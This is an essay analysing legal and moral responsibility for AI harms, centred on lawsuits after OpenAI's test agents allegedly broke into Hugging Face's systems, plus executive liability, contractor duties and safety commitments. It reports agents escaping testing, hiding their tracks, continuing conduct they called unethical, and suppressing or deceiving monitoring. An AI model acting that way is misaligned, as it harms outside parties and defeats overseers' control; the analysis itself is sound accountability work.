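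Neither system works well for a disaster so large that it bankrupts the developer. Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance, starting when a developer uses a model internally, or perhaps earlier. For risks that insurers will not cover, he wants courts to consider punitive damages (an extra sum meant to punish) scaled to the size of the risk. This last proposal is the hardest to defend when the developer took proper care. It would be odd to punish a company that had done nothing wrong, and California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud.

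According to Weil, legislators in Rhode Island and New York have introduced bills that combine the two remedies. A developer would be liable, however careful it had been, if its AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it, and no user or intermediary had intended that conduct or been negligent about it. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is narrower. Lopez describes it as making companies liable when their agents hack into other people's systems. A narrow rule like this seems easier to justify than strict liability for all advanced AI development, because it covers a recognisable danger and does not require courts to decide which models are inherently dangerous.

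All these remedies assume that somebody can find the company behind the agent. Lopez imagines an agent that copies itself to a rented server and pays for it with money that only the agent controls. Nobody has documented such a case, but strict liability would do little for the victims unless they could trace the agent to its developer.

### What AB 316 changes

In California, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed a claimant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316 added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, which took effect on 1 January 2026.

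AB 316 prevents a developer from arguing that its agent's own decision broke the chain of causes between the company's conduct and the damage, as a stranger's unexpected crime sometimes does. But it does not make the developer liable for everything its AI does. The claimant still has to prove every part of the claim, and the defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

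Under AB 316, a developer cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent caused the harm, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. Courts may find it hard to separate the two arguments, since the evidence for both may be much the same. The law rules out the quickest way of arguing for a responsibility gap in court, but leaves room for Matthias's point about foresight.

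### LASST v. OpenAI

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit advocacy group, filed the first lawsuit over the break-in, suing OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 September 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the defendants are OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, was not acting.

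LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer crime statute by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission or causing others to do so, by taking or using data, and by introducing a "computer contaminant". The statute lets the owner or lessee of a computer sue. LASST is neither, so it relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge a business practice for breaking another law. Lotz (2026) reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* that LASST also calls OpenAI's practices unfair because the company makes outsiders bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions.

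To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, LASST must show that it lost money or property. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society groups and the public about the incident. That may be enough under *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, provided it would have done so without the lawsuit. OpenAI could reply that explaining AI incidents is LASST's normal work.

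Knowledge is a bigger problem. LASST claims that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint cites METR's finding that some agents' reasoning described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", which helps LASST if an agent's knowledge counts as OpenAI's. But a court would first have to accept that software can know something in the legal sense, and then attribute that knowledge to the company. AB 316 does not establish either point. LASST points out that OpenAI developed and deployed the agents and concludes that it is "thus responsible", which goes beyond what the statute provides.

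If the knowledge has to be an employee's, LASST must show that someone at OpenAI knew the agents would access other companies' computers, or was wilfully blind to it. There is little public evidence of either. Staff had seen agents use the internet without permission, so LASST could argue that general awareness of unauthorised access is enough, but this would make "knowingly" mean nearly the same as "negligently".

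LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from knowingly accessing computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents, and from continuing unlawful or unfair practices. It is not asking for damages. The ban on knowing access might achieve little, because another attack like the one in July would not break it if OpenAI's staff did not know about that attack and only their knowledge counts. A requirement to change how OpenAI runs its tests would be more useful, and ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to unsafe development practices.

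OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, called the break-in "a serious incident" but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". News outlets had reported no hearing or ruling in the case by late November 2026.

California's own lawsuit, filed on 16 November, avoids some of these problems. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public. The attorney general does not have to show that the state lost money, and can rely on the July attack as well as the risk of future ones.

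### The dispute over "rogue"

News reports and politicians often call the agents "rogue", which suggests that they broke away from whoever was in charge. Nguyen, Meyer and their co-authors think that this word and "misaligned" both help OpenAI. Their article presents their report for Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), which treats the incident as a case of "AI model hazards", meaning conventional failures of operational and technical safeguards for which companies can be held accountable. They argue that a model's outputs result from human decisions and do not reflect any intent or knowledge of its own. They warn that investigators who begin by asking why the model behaved as it did may help the company present the attack as a strange event that nobody could have expected.

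California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, makes a similar argument. In a statement quoted by CBS News, he dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed OpenAI's culture. The Mondaq commentary even objects to the word "escaped", arguing that the models had been given a puzzle and simply solved it well.

That last description leaves out too much. METR's report, as quoted in LASST's complaint, says that the agents did not try to notify humans, and ABC News reports that they tried to cover their tracks. The agents noted in their own reasoning that they were doing something forbidden and carried on, although an agent can write that its conduct is unethical without understanding ethics as a person does. Fixing the test environment would not change this tendency to carry on, so investigators need to study the models as well as the managers. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and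 Hendrycks, 2026) groups the break-in with Anthropic's cases as models that "escape internal testing", a problem that several developers share.

Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that these agents could not be controlled. The agents did stop when OpenAI shut them down. But the Associated Press reports that OpenAI found in the autumn that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring. These were not necessarily the same agents, but the finding suggests that control can fail in ways that a better-run test would not fully prevent. Bonta includes the finding in his complaint and accuses OpenAI's models of trying to deceive their monitors, while rejecting the "rogue" story. These positions are consistent, because a developer that knows its models may deceive their monitors has more reason to be careful.

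What the agents did can therefore fairly be called "rogue" without excusing OpenAI. A tiger that escapes its cage acts without instruction, and its keeper still has to pay for the harm it causes. The word is misleading when people use it to suggest that nobody could have foreseen the danger.

OpenAI's critics also disagree about what the agents knew. LASST says that the agents knew they had no permission and wants that knowledge to count against the company. Nguyen and colleagues deny that the agents had any knowledge. If a judge agrees with Nguyen and colleagues, LASST will have to prove what OpenAI's employees knew.

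## How responsibility is divided among staff, executives and partner firms

OpenAI's August report did not name the person or team that approved the restart of its cyber evaluations on 7 July 2026. A name would help but probably wouldn't settle who was to blame. Different staff had designed the tests, weakened the models' refusals, investigated the June alert and rebuilt the internal service, and each could blame the others.

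The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in "Moral Responsibility of Public Officials" (1980). When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is hard to identify anyone who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson rejected blaming whoever is at the top, because that ignores what the person knew and could control. He also rejected blaming everybody, because that holds a filing clerk as responsible as a minister. He preferred to judge people by what they contributed and whether they did so knowingly and freely. He gave little weight to the excuse that someone else would have done the same, since a large organisation can nearly always find a replacement and the excuse would therefore cover almost everyone.

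Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Faulty code, missing hardware safeguards, poor testing and the manufacturer's slow response to complaints all contributed, and different people were involved in each. She also thought accountability suffers because people treat bugs as inevitable and blame the computer, and because companies claim to own software while disclaiming liability for it. The dispute over calling OpenAI's agents "rogue" is a recent version of her worry about blaming the computer.

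### When no single vote makes a difference

Suppose a developer has five reviewers and needs three votes to release a model. All five vote yes, although the evidence they had should have worried any careful reader, and the model does serious harm.

Courts usually test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. If any one reviewer had voted no, the model would still have been released by four votes to one. So none of the five votes is a but-for cause of the release, even though together they caused it.

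The NESS test avoids this result. Any three yes votes are enough for a release, and each vote in a group of three is necessary for that group to be enough. Five reviewers can form ten such groups, and each reviewer belongs to six of them, so every yes vote is a cause. The two tests agree only when the vote is close:

| Vote | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
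| 5 to 0 | Nobody | All five reviewers |
| 4 to 1 | Nobody | The four who voted yes |
| 3 to 2 | The three who voted yes | The three who voted yes |

Under the but-for test, if a committee decision had at least one more supporter than it needed, no supporter is responsible, because the decision would have passed without that person's vote. This can't be right, because a committee could then protect its members by making sure that its bad decisions were unanimous.

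Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees build the NESS test into a theory of blame in "An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility" (2012). On their account, a person is responsible for an outcome if she can act on reasons, her act was a NESS cause of the outcome, and she had a reasonable opportunity to act in a way that would not have contributed to it. Each reviewer could have avoided being a cause of the release by voting no, even though none of them could have stopped it alone.

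This seems right about the yes votes, but it suggests that voting no is enough. A reviewer who thinks the model is dangerous and votes no without saying why has avoided contributing to the release. But explaining her reasons might have changed two colleagues' minds, which would have stopped it.

The order of voting also complicates blame. Suppose the reviewers vote in turn around the table and the decision is final after three yes votes. The fourth and fifth yes votes then arguably cause nothing, but it would be odd if those reviewers' blame depended on where they sat. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what they knowingly take part in together, whether or not their own part made a difference. On that view, all five reviewers are accountable for the release. Causation still matters for legal liability, because courts normally require it before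 ordering anyone to pay.

### Whether blaming the company excuses its staff

Blaming a developer doesn't reduce the blame its staff deserve. If two burglars carry off a safe that neither could lift alone, each is fully to blame, and catching the second doesn't make the first any less guilty. The size of each party's share does matter for compensation, because a victim recovers the cost of the damage only once, and whatever the company pays, its employees don't have to.

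List and Pettit think that a company is responsible in addition to its members. Individuals can be responsible for how they designed the organisation, for belonging to it, or for what they did in its name, while the organisation is responsible for the decision it reached. Those who doubt that a company is a group agent will say instead that blaming the company leaves the people responsible unidentified. Neither view reduces the reviewers' own blame.

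The company's conduct can still reduce the blame an individual deserves by giving her an excuse. If managers left a bad test result out of the papers they gave reviewers, or allowed only twenty minutes to read four hundred pages, a reviewer's yes vote is easier to forgive. The managers wouldn't share that excuse, because they created the problem.

Blaming the company can also protect individuals in practice, because prosecutors may have little reason to work out who did what once the company has paid to end an investigation. In 2015 the U.S. deputy attorney general, Sally Yates, tried to counter this with a memorandum telling prosecutors to give companies credit for cooperating only if they handed over all relevant facts about the individuals involved.

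The space shuttle *Challenger* disaster shows how position, knowledge and protest affect a person's share of blame. On the evening before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that rubber seals might fail in the cold. Four senior managers then conferred among themselves and unanimously recommended the launch. One of them, Robert Lund, had at first agreed with the engineers but changed his mind after a superior told him to put on his "management hat". The seals failed and seven astronauts died.

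Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, understood the danger as well as anyone, but he hardly deserves blame for the decision because he had no vote and had argued against the launch as hard as he could. Lund had both the knowledge and a vote. Pressure from his superior may partly excuse him, though resisting such pressure was a large part of his job as head of engineering. Boisjoly's protest increased the other managers' blame, because they could not claim ignorance after hearing the engineers.

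An objection has to reach someone who can act on it. Complaining to a colleague at lunch achieves little, and an engineer who objects in writing but then switches off the safeguard as instructed still shares the blame. Blame also depends on how much a person would lose by refusing. A senior researcher who can find another job in a week has less excuse for going along than a junior contractor whose visa depends on her employer.

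### The Uber and Cruise crashes

US prosecutors reached opposite results in two cases involving self-driving cars. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, they charged the safety driver, not the company. After a Cruise robotaxi badly injured a pedestrian in 2023, the company accepted criminal liability and no employee was charged.

In 2019, the U.S. National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the Uber crash. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and its designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had turned off the car's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had a television show playing on her phone. The board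 named her inattention as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers as contributing factors. A local prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber in 2019. Vasquez received three years' probation in 2023.

People in Vasquez's position may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers, the nearest human absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), Elish discusses the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the loss of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on the operators and pilots.

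Vasquez only partly fits the description. She could have braked, but she wasn't watching the road, which was her whole job. But Uber had asked one person to sit for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself and to react within seconds when it didn't. People are known to be bad at this, and Uber had removed both the colleague and the braking system that might have made up for it. Under the NESS test, her inattention and Uber's decisions were both causes. Elish's idea explains why an inquiry can stop too early once it finds a guilty operator, though it doesn't make Vasquez innocent.

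On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the federal road safety regulator the next day left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before Cruise's staff met regulators that day. In some of the meetings, staff played a video of the crash and relied on regulators to notice the dragging themselves, but a poor internet connection disrupted the video.

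In November 2024, Cruise admitted to submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Prosecutors deferred the prosecution, meaning they would drop the charge if Cruise kept to the terms. They announced no charges against individuals, although the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had resigned and Cruise had dismissed nine other senior staff.

The prosecutors in the two cases were looking at different wrongs. In Arizona they had a death and a video of a driver looking down, while in California there was no driver and they had a document filed in the company's name. The outcomes therefore don't show that Vasquez was more to blame than Uber, or that Cruise was more to blame than its managers. The cases also didn't settle what Uber deserved as a company or which of the hundred people at Cruise should have corrected the report.

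AI agents, like the robotaxi, have no human operator, but a company under pressure could still blame an employee who was close to the incident. In the Hugging Face incident, the people most likely to be blamed are the on-call staff who advised on 27 June that the evaluation did not need to be stopped. Their advice was probably a mistake, but someone more senior had decided to run those tests with weakened safeguards and without a rule on when to escalate a warning.

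### When an executive is personally liable

Being in charge of a company does not normally make someone liable for its wrongs. American law has two main ways to hold an executive liable, one based roughly on the executive's position and the other on taking part in the wrongdoing.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine bases an executive's liability on their position. In 1971, food inspectors found signs of rodents in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. They warned the company, came back in 1972 and found more. Acme's president, John Park, worked in Philadelphia and had left the problem to staff he considered dependable. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, for which he was fined $250, in *United States v. Park* (1975). Prosecutors had to show that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or promptly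 correct the violation and that he had failed to do so, but not that he had taken part in the offence or intended it. He could have defended himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

Park deserved some blame, because a similar problem at another warehouse had already given him reason to doubt the staff he relied on. But the doctrine doesn't strictly require blame, and an executive who had no such warning could be convicted under it. Courts have mostly confined it to laws protecting public health, such as those on food, medicines and pollution. The head of an AI developer could be convicted under it only if a legislature passed a criminal law that courts read in the same way. Such a law would give chief executives a strong reason to find out what their test teams were doing, whereas the English directing-mind test gives them a reason not to.

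Under direct-participation liability, which applies to ordinary civil claims, an officer who commits a civil wrong, or directs or authorises others to commit it, is personally liable even if she was acting for the company. In *Miller v. Keyser* (2002), the Texas Supreme Court held a builder's sales agent personally liable under the state's consumer law for telling buyers that their plots were larger than they were, even though he was doing his job and might not have known the statements were false. A claimant must show what the individual did, but doesn't have to show that the company is a sham.

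### Florida's and Texas's claims against Sam Altman

Florida was the first state to sue both OpenAI and its chief executive, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. Its suit of 1 June 2026 is about ChatGPT and predates the Hugging Face incident. The Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold Altman personally liable for "reckless and willful conduct", and alleges that he did the following:

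- He personally directed ChatGPT's design, safety policies and release, and chose which features went into production.
- In 2024, OpenAI brought forward the launch of its GPT-4o model to beat Google by a day, and cut the safety evaluation from months to one week. When safety staff asked for more time, Altman overruled them.
- In 2023, he told OpenAI's president that its lawyers had said a model didn't need a safety review. The general counsel, asked about this, replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".
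- He advertised GPT-5 as having a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

No court has tested these allegations in this case. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and relies on "information and belief" for the rest. Much of the material about Altman comes from an article in *The New Yorker* and other press reports. In the paragraph on GPT-4o, the state cites a source for an employee's remark that colleagues planned the launch party before they knew the model was safe, but none for the claim that Altman personally overruled anyone. The case against him may depend heavily on whether the state can find a witness or an email to support that claim.

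Florida brings ten claims, nine of them against Altman. What it must prove about him differs between them:

| Claim | What Florida must show about Altman |
|---|---|
| Unfair, unconscionable or deceptive practices (four claims) | He took part in the practices or, on a broader reading, had the power to control them. For penalties, he also knew or should have known that they were unfair or deceptive |
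| Negligence and gross negligence | He personally owed the public a duty of care and breached it. For gross negligence, he also consciously disregarded the danger |
| Defective product (two claims) | ChatGPT is a product, it was defective or lacked warnings, and he counts as one of its suppliers |
| Public nuisance | His own unreasonable conduct contributed to a harm to the public |
| Fraud | Nothing, because this claim is against the OpenAI companies only |

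The consumer-protection claims look the strongest. In *KC Leisure v. Haber* (2008), a Florida appeals court required that individuals directly participate in the improper dealings to be held personally liable. The state alleges that Altman "personally participated" in the conduct and that he "generally controlled, directed, approved, and ratified" it. His own advertising claims are the easiest part to prove because he made them in public. But a court could regard the remark about experts as exaggeration that no sensible buyer takes literally, and the remark doesn't address whether ChatGPT is safe for children.

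The gross negligence claim is the closest to the ordinary idea of blame. If Altman overruled staff who were asking for time to look for dangers, he had the authority, the warning and a safer option. The state would still have to connect the short evaluation with later harm. It points out that several people who died or were harmed had used GPT-4o, and that OpenAI has admitted the model became too flattering. But that admission concerned an update in April 2025, almost a year after the launch, so a longer evaluation in 2024 would not have examined that update.

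The product claims fit Altman poorly because strict liability for products falls on those who make and sell them, and a chief executive ordinarily does neither in his own right. Surprisingly, Florida also leaves him out of the fraud claim, even though it accuses him of "a pattern of deception". The fraud claim is about specific assurances on teenagers' safety, which the state attributes to the company's marketing.

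Altman lives in California, so he can also argue that a Florida court has no power over him personally. The state answers that he approved conduct that affected people in Florida. The state's argument would fail if he had only run a company whose product is available there.

Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman was briefly in federal court before a judge returned it to state court in September, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. On 28 September the state asked for a temporary injunction. According to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, its motion uses the Hugging Face breach and other incidents involving OpenAI's agents as evidence. The state also quotes Altman's calls for the industry to slow down, and claims that the defendants "have publicly endorsed" an injunction. This claim is weak, because someone can want rules for every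 developer without admitting that his own company has broken the law. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the case as under deliberation. Florida had also opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April, before it sued, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

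Texas followed with a suit on 23 October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Texas AG Accuses OpenAI of Failing to Protect Children* reports that the state named six OpenAI entities and Altman, and asked the court to hold him personally liable for his alleged involvement in misleading statements about ChatGPT's safety. Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026) describes the petition's two counts, one under the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act and the other under the SCOPE Act, a law on children's online safety.

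Under the first, Texas has to show that Altman made misleading statements or took part in making them. *Miller v. Keyser* should help the state with anything he said himself, because it means his job title won't protect him. It helps less with statements by OpenAI's marketing staff, unless he directed or approved them. The SCOPE Act puts duties on companies that run online services, such as giving parents control over a child's data, so it is harder to see how Altman personally breached it. IBTimes UK adds that other court cases have challenged whether Texas can enforce the Act.

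Texas's suit should not count as independent support for Florida's, because both states have hired the same outside lawyer, Ashley Keller, and both accuse OpenAI of "a web of deceit and the exploitation of users". Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*, also points out that the Texas attorney general is running for the U.S. Senate with money from Elon Musk, a competitor of Altman's, and has taken no action against Musk's chatbot. These facts are a reason to wait for evidence before treating two lawsuits that name Altman as a sign of his personal guilt, though they don't show that the allegations are false.

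OpenAI's public replies have focused on the product. The company told FOX 7 Austin that it works with experts to improve ChatGPT's safeguards and wants policies "that apply to the entire AI industry" (*Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*). It told Engadget that ChatGPT "is not responsible for this terrible crime", referring to the Florida State University shooting that prompted Florida's investigation. These replies don't address whether Altman overruled safety staff.

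OpenAI's arguments in separate lawsuits by victims of the shooting give a better idea of the defence to expect. It argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also denies that ChatGPT is a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports that on 25 November OpenAI was asking a federal court to dismiss amended versions of these suits. If OpenAI wins on these points, Altman will probably benefit too, since he can hardly be liable for taking part in something that was not a legal wrong.

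British Columbia has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, according to Bot Mutiny. Alabama's attorney general announced a consumer-protection inquiry into both after the Hugging Face break-in (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). As of late November 2026, no court was reported to have decided whether Altman is personally liable in any of these matters.

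### What a developer can leave to a partner firm

Many of the people involved in an AI project work for other companies. Developers rent computing power, sell their models through business partners and hire specialists to test them. In 2026 Meta attributed intrusions during tests of its models to Irregular, a contractor that specialises in AI security. Google and Anthropic had related cases.

Meta's explanation may be accurate, but it doesn't show whether the contractor built a leaky test environment against clear instructions or Meta approved the design. It also doesn't show whether Meta told the contractor everything it knew about how its models behave or withheld a warning. Outsiders can't judge how responsibility was divided just from knowing that a contractor ran the test, any more than they can from knowing that a change to Grok was "unauthorised".

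In American law, a company that hires an independent contractor is generally not vicariously liable for the contractor's negligence, because it doesn't control how the contractor does the work. But the company is liable for its own carelessness if it chose an incompetent contractor, gave bad instructions, or kept control over part of the work and handled that part badly. It may also be liable for the contractor's carelessness when the work is dangerous without special precautions. Testing how well a model can attack computers seems to fit that description, though courts have developed this exception mainly for physical harm.

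Some duties stay with a company or person even when someone else does the work. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed and she hit another car. A mechanic had overhauled the brakes badly three months earlier, and she had no reason to suspect it. California's Supreme Court still held her liable, because she could not delegate the duty to keep her brakes in order. She could try to recover the money from the mechanic, but the victim didn't have to pursue him for it. No court has ruled that containing AI models is a duty of this kind. The case for treating it as one is fairly strong, since the outsiders whose computers are at risk have no say in whom the developer hires.

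A developer can have an outside firm run a test and agree by contract that the firm will bear the cost of an accident. Even if the law lets the developer off, though, it cannot delegate decisions that only it has the information to make. Before the July break-in, OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission and share a message board. An outside tester would have needed to know this to choose adequate barriers, and only OpenAI could have provided that information. The developer also decides whether to supply a model with weakened safeguards. It should be able to stop the test, and it is to blame if it gives up that ability.

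A specialist contractor that accepts a dangerous model and forgets to isolate it from the internet deserves blame for that mistake, even if the client should have checked. A firm that tests models for several developers may also be the first to notice that the models all escape in the same way, and could then warn the developers. If confidentiality terms prevent the firm from warning them, the developers who insisted on those terms share the blame.

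Courts can divide fault between companies when they have the evidence. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people, a federal judge assigned 67% of the fault to BP, which was drilling the well, 30% to Transocean, which owned the rig and employed most of its crew, and 3% to Halliburton, which supplied the cement. BP's large share reflected its own staff's risky decisions about the well. An AI developer that designs a test and hires a contractor only to run it could likewise expect to bear most of the fault if the test caused harm.

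When two firms share a safety check, each may assume that the other is enforcing it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint board that was supposed to approve major releases. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine with an early form of GPT-4 in India without the board's prior approval. Microsoft at first disputed this and later confirmed it. Florida appears to refer to the same episode when it alleges that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about a release that had not completed a required safety review. Microsoft is more obviously to blame for skipping the check, but OpenAI's executives are also to blame if they knew and didn't tell their own directors, who were relying on a safeguard that had already failed.

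## When a safety commitment binds the company that makes it

Microsoft and OpenAI had both agreed to use their joint board, so each had a clear complaint if the other skipped it. Most safety commitments are less clear because no second party signs them. A developer usually announces them in a policy or a post by its chief executive. If it later does something different, outsiders may call this a broken promise, while the developer replies that it had only described its plans.

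### What makes a statement the company's promise

A company can talk about its future conduct without promising anything. "We expect our next model to be safe" is a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having broken their word. "We hope to lead the industry on safety" is an aspiration, and "I think we should slow down" is one executive's opinion. A statement is the company's promise only if it meets these conditions:

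- The speaker has the authority to commit the company.
- The content is definite enough for people to tell whether the company has done what it promised.
- There is someone to whom the company owes the promise.
- That person has not released the company from it.

Under American agency law, a company must also honour a promise made with apparent authority, even without a board vote. Apparent authority exists when the company's own behaviour gave the listener good reason to think the speaker could commit it. In *Lee v. Jenkins Brothers* (1959), a man claimed a pension that he said the company's president had promised when recruiting him decades earlier. The company replied that the president had no power to make such a promise, but a federal appeals court thought a jury could find that the president had apparent authority. Courts are less willing to find apparent authority for extraordinary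 promises, such as a promise to sell the whole business. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's chief executive can probably commit the company to hiring outside evaluators, but probably not to giving up AI.

A company can call a statement a commitment without promising anything specific. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that the company's "first commitment is to build AI in service of humanity". OpenAI could defend almost any decision as serving humanity. A promise to publish a risk report every six months is easier to check, because outsiders can see whether each report appears on time.

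Philosophers disagree about how a promise comes to be owed to someone. Margaret Gilbert, in *Rights and Demands* (2018), explains promises as joint commitments. Two people make a joint commitment when each openly expresses readiness to be committed together with the other, and neither can then withdraw without the other's agreement. Someone who privately decides to run every morning can change her mind whenever she likes. If she promises a friend to meet him at seven and he accepts, she needs his consent to cancel, and he has a standing to rebuke her that a passer-by doesn't have.

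T.M. Scanlon's account, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), depends on assurance rather than on a joint commitment. Suppose a person deliberately leads someone to expect that he will do something, knowing that she wants to be sure of it, and both understand this. He must then do it unless she releases him or he has a special justification.

The two accounts differ on what a developer owes when it posts a safety policy on its website. On Gilbert's account, it is hard to identify the other party to the commitment, because the public never accepted the policy. The policy looks more like the runner's private decision, so the developer can drop it. On Scanlon's account, the developer may owe something to the people it set out to reassure, such as a researcher who turned down another job because of the policy. Scanlon's account seems better here, because developers publish these policies partly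 to be trusted, and they benefit from the trust. But it protects only reasonable expectations, so a researcher who read that the developer might revise the policy cannot complain merely because it did.

Under English law, a company can bind itself to the public at large. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), the company had advertised a £100 reward for anyone who used its smoke ball as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill used the ball as directed and caught influenza, and the company had to pay her because she had accepted its offer by using the ball. A company usually doesn't ask readers of its safety policy to do anything, so the policy is unlikely to create a contract with them.

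Releasing a developer from its commitment is difficult for the same reason. Nobody can excuse it on behalf of everyone who relied on its policy, in the way a friend can excuse the runner. If a developer wants to withdraw, the fairest substitute for being released is probably to announce the change early enough for those people to respond, and to give honest reasons.

### Five kinds of commitment

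| Commitment | To whom the developer owes it | Who may change it | What counts as breach | What remedy follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy, such as a safety framework | Nobody named, but arguably staff, customers and others who rely on it | The developer | Acting against the version in force | Criticism and resignations. A court can act only if another law applies |
| Pledge to governments, such as the White House accord | The governments and perhaps the other signatories | In practice, each company can withdraw | Failing to do what the text describes | Political pressure |
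| Agreement with an attorney general, such as OpenAI's 2025 memorandum with California | The state | Normally both parties together | Failing to carry out a term | The state can ask a court to enforce it, or take up its original objection again |
| Claim made to consumers, such as "we monitor our models closely" | The people who may rely on it | The developer can stop making the claim, but cannot undo past ones | Making a statement that is likely to mislead | Court orders, penalties and repayment |
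| Statutory duty, such as the duties in California's SB 53 | The state, on the public's behalf | The legislature, although the developer can rewrite its own framework | Failing to publish the framework, failing to follow it, or making false statements about it | A civil penalty, if the attorney general sues |

The memorandum with California is the clearest promise of the five. An authorised representative signed it, the state gave something in return, and OpenAI cannot release itself from the promise. Gilbert and Scanlon would both count it as binding.

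One sentence can also belong to several of these kinds. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it tests dangerous models in isolation. If it repeats this to customers, the sentence becomes a claim made to consumers. If a statute requires the developer to follow its framework, the sentence also describes a legal duty.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It ranked models by AI Safety Levels and set safeguards for each level. Anthropic wrote in that version that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the idea, describing the policy as "a public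 commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless measures were in place to keep the risk acceptable.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Most of the demanding safeguards are now in the recommendations, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix adds commitments that apply only when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

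For models that could help a moderately resourced team of experts create new biological weapons, Anthropic has promised less than it thinks safety would require. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such a model will not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early.

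Much of the new policy consists of forecasts and aspirations. For models that might sabotage the company's work, Anthropic says it expects to meet its own recommendations but cannot guarantee that it will. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals that are "not hard commitments", though the company will publicly grade itself against them. Other parts meet the conditions for a promise. Anthropic will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and the reports must cover any internal model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

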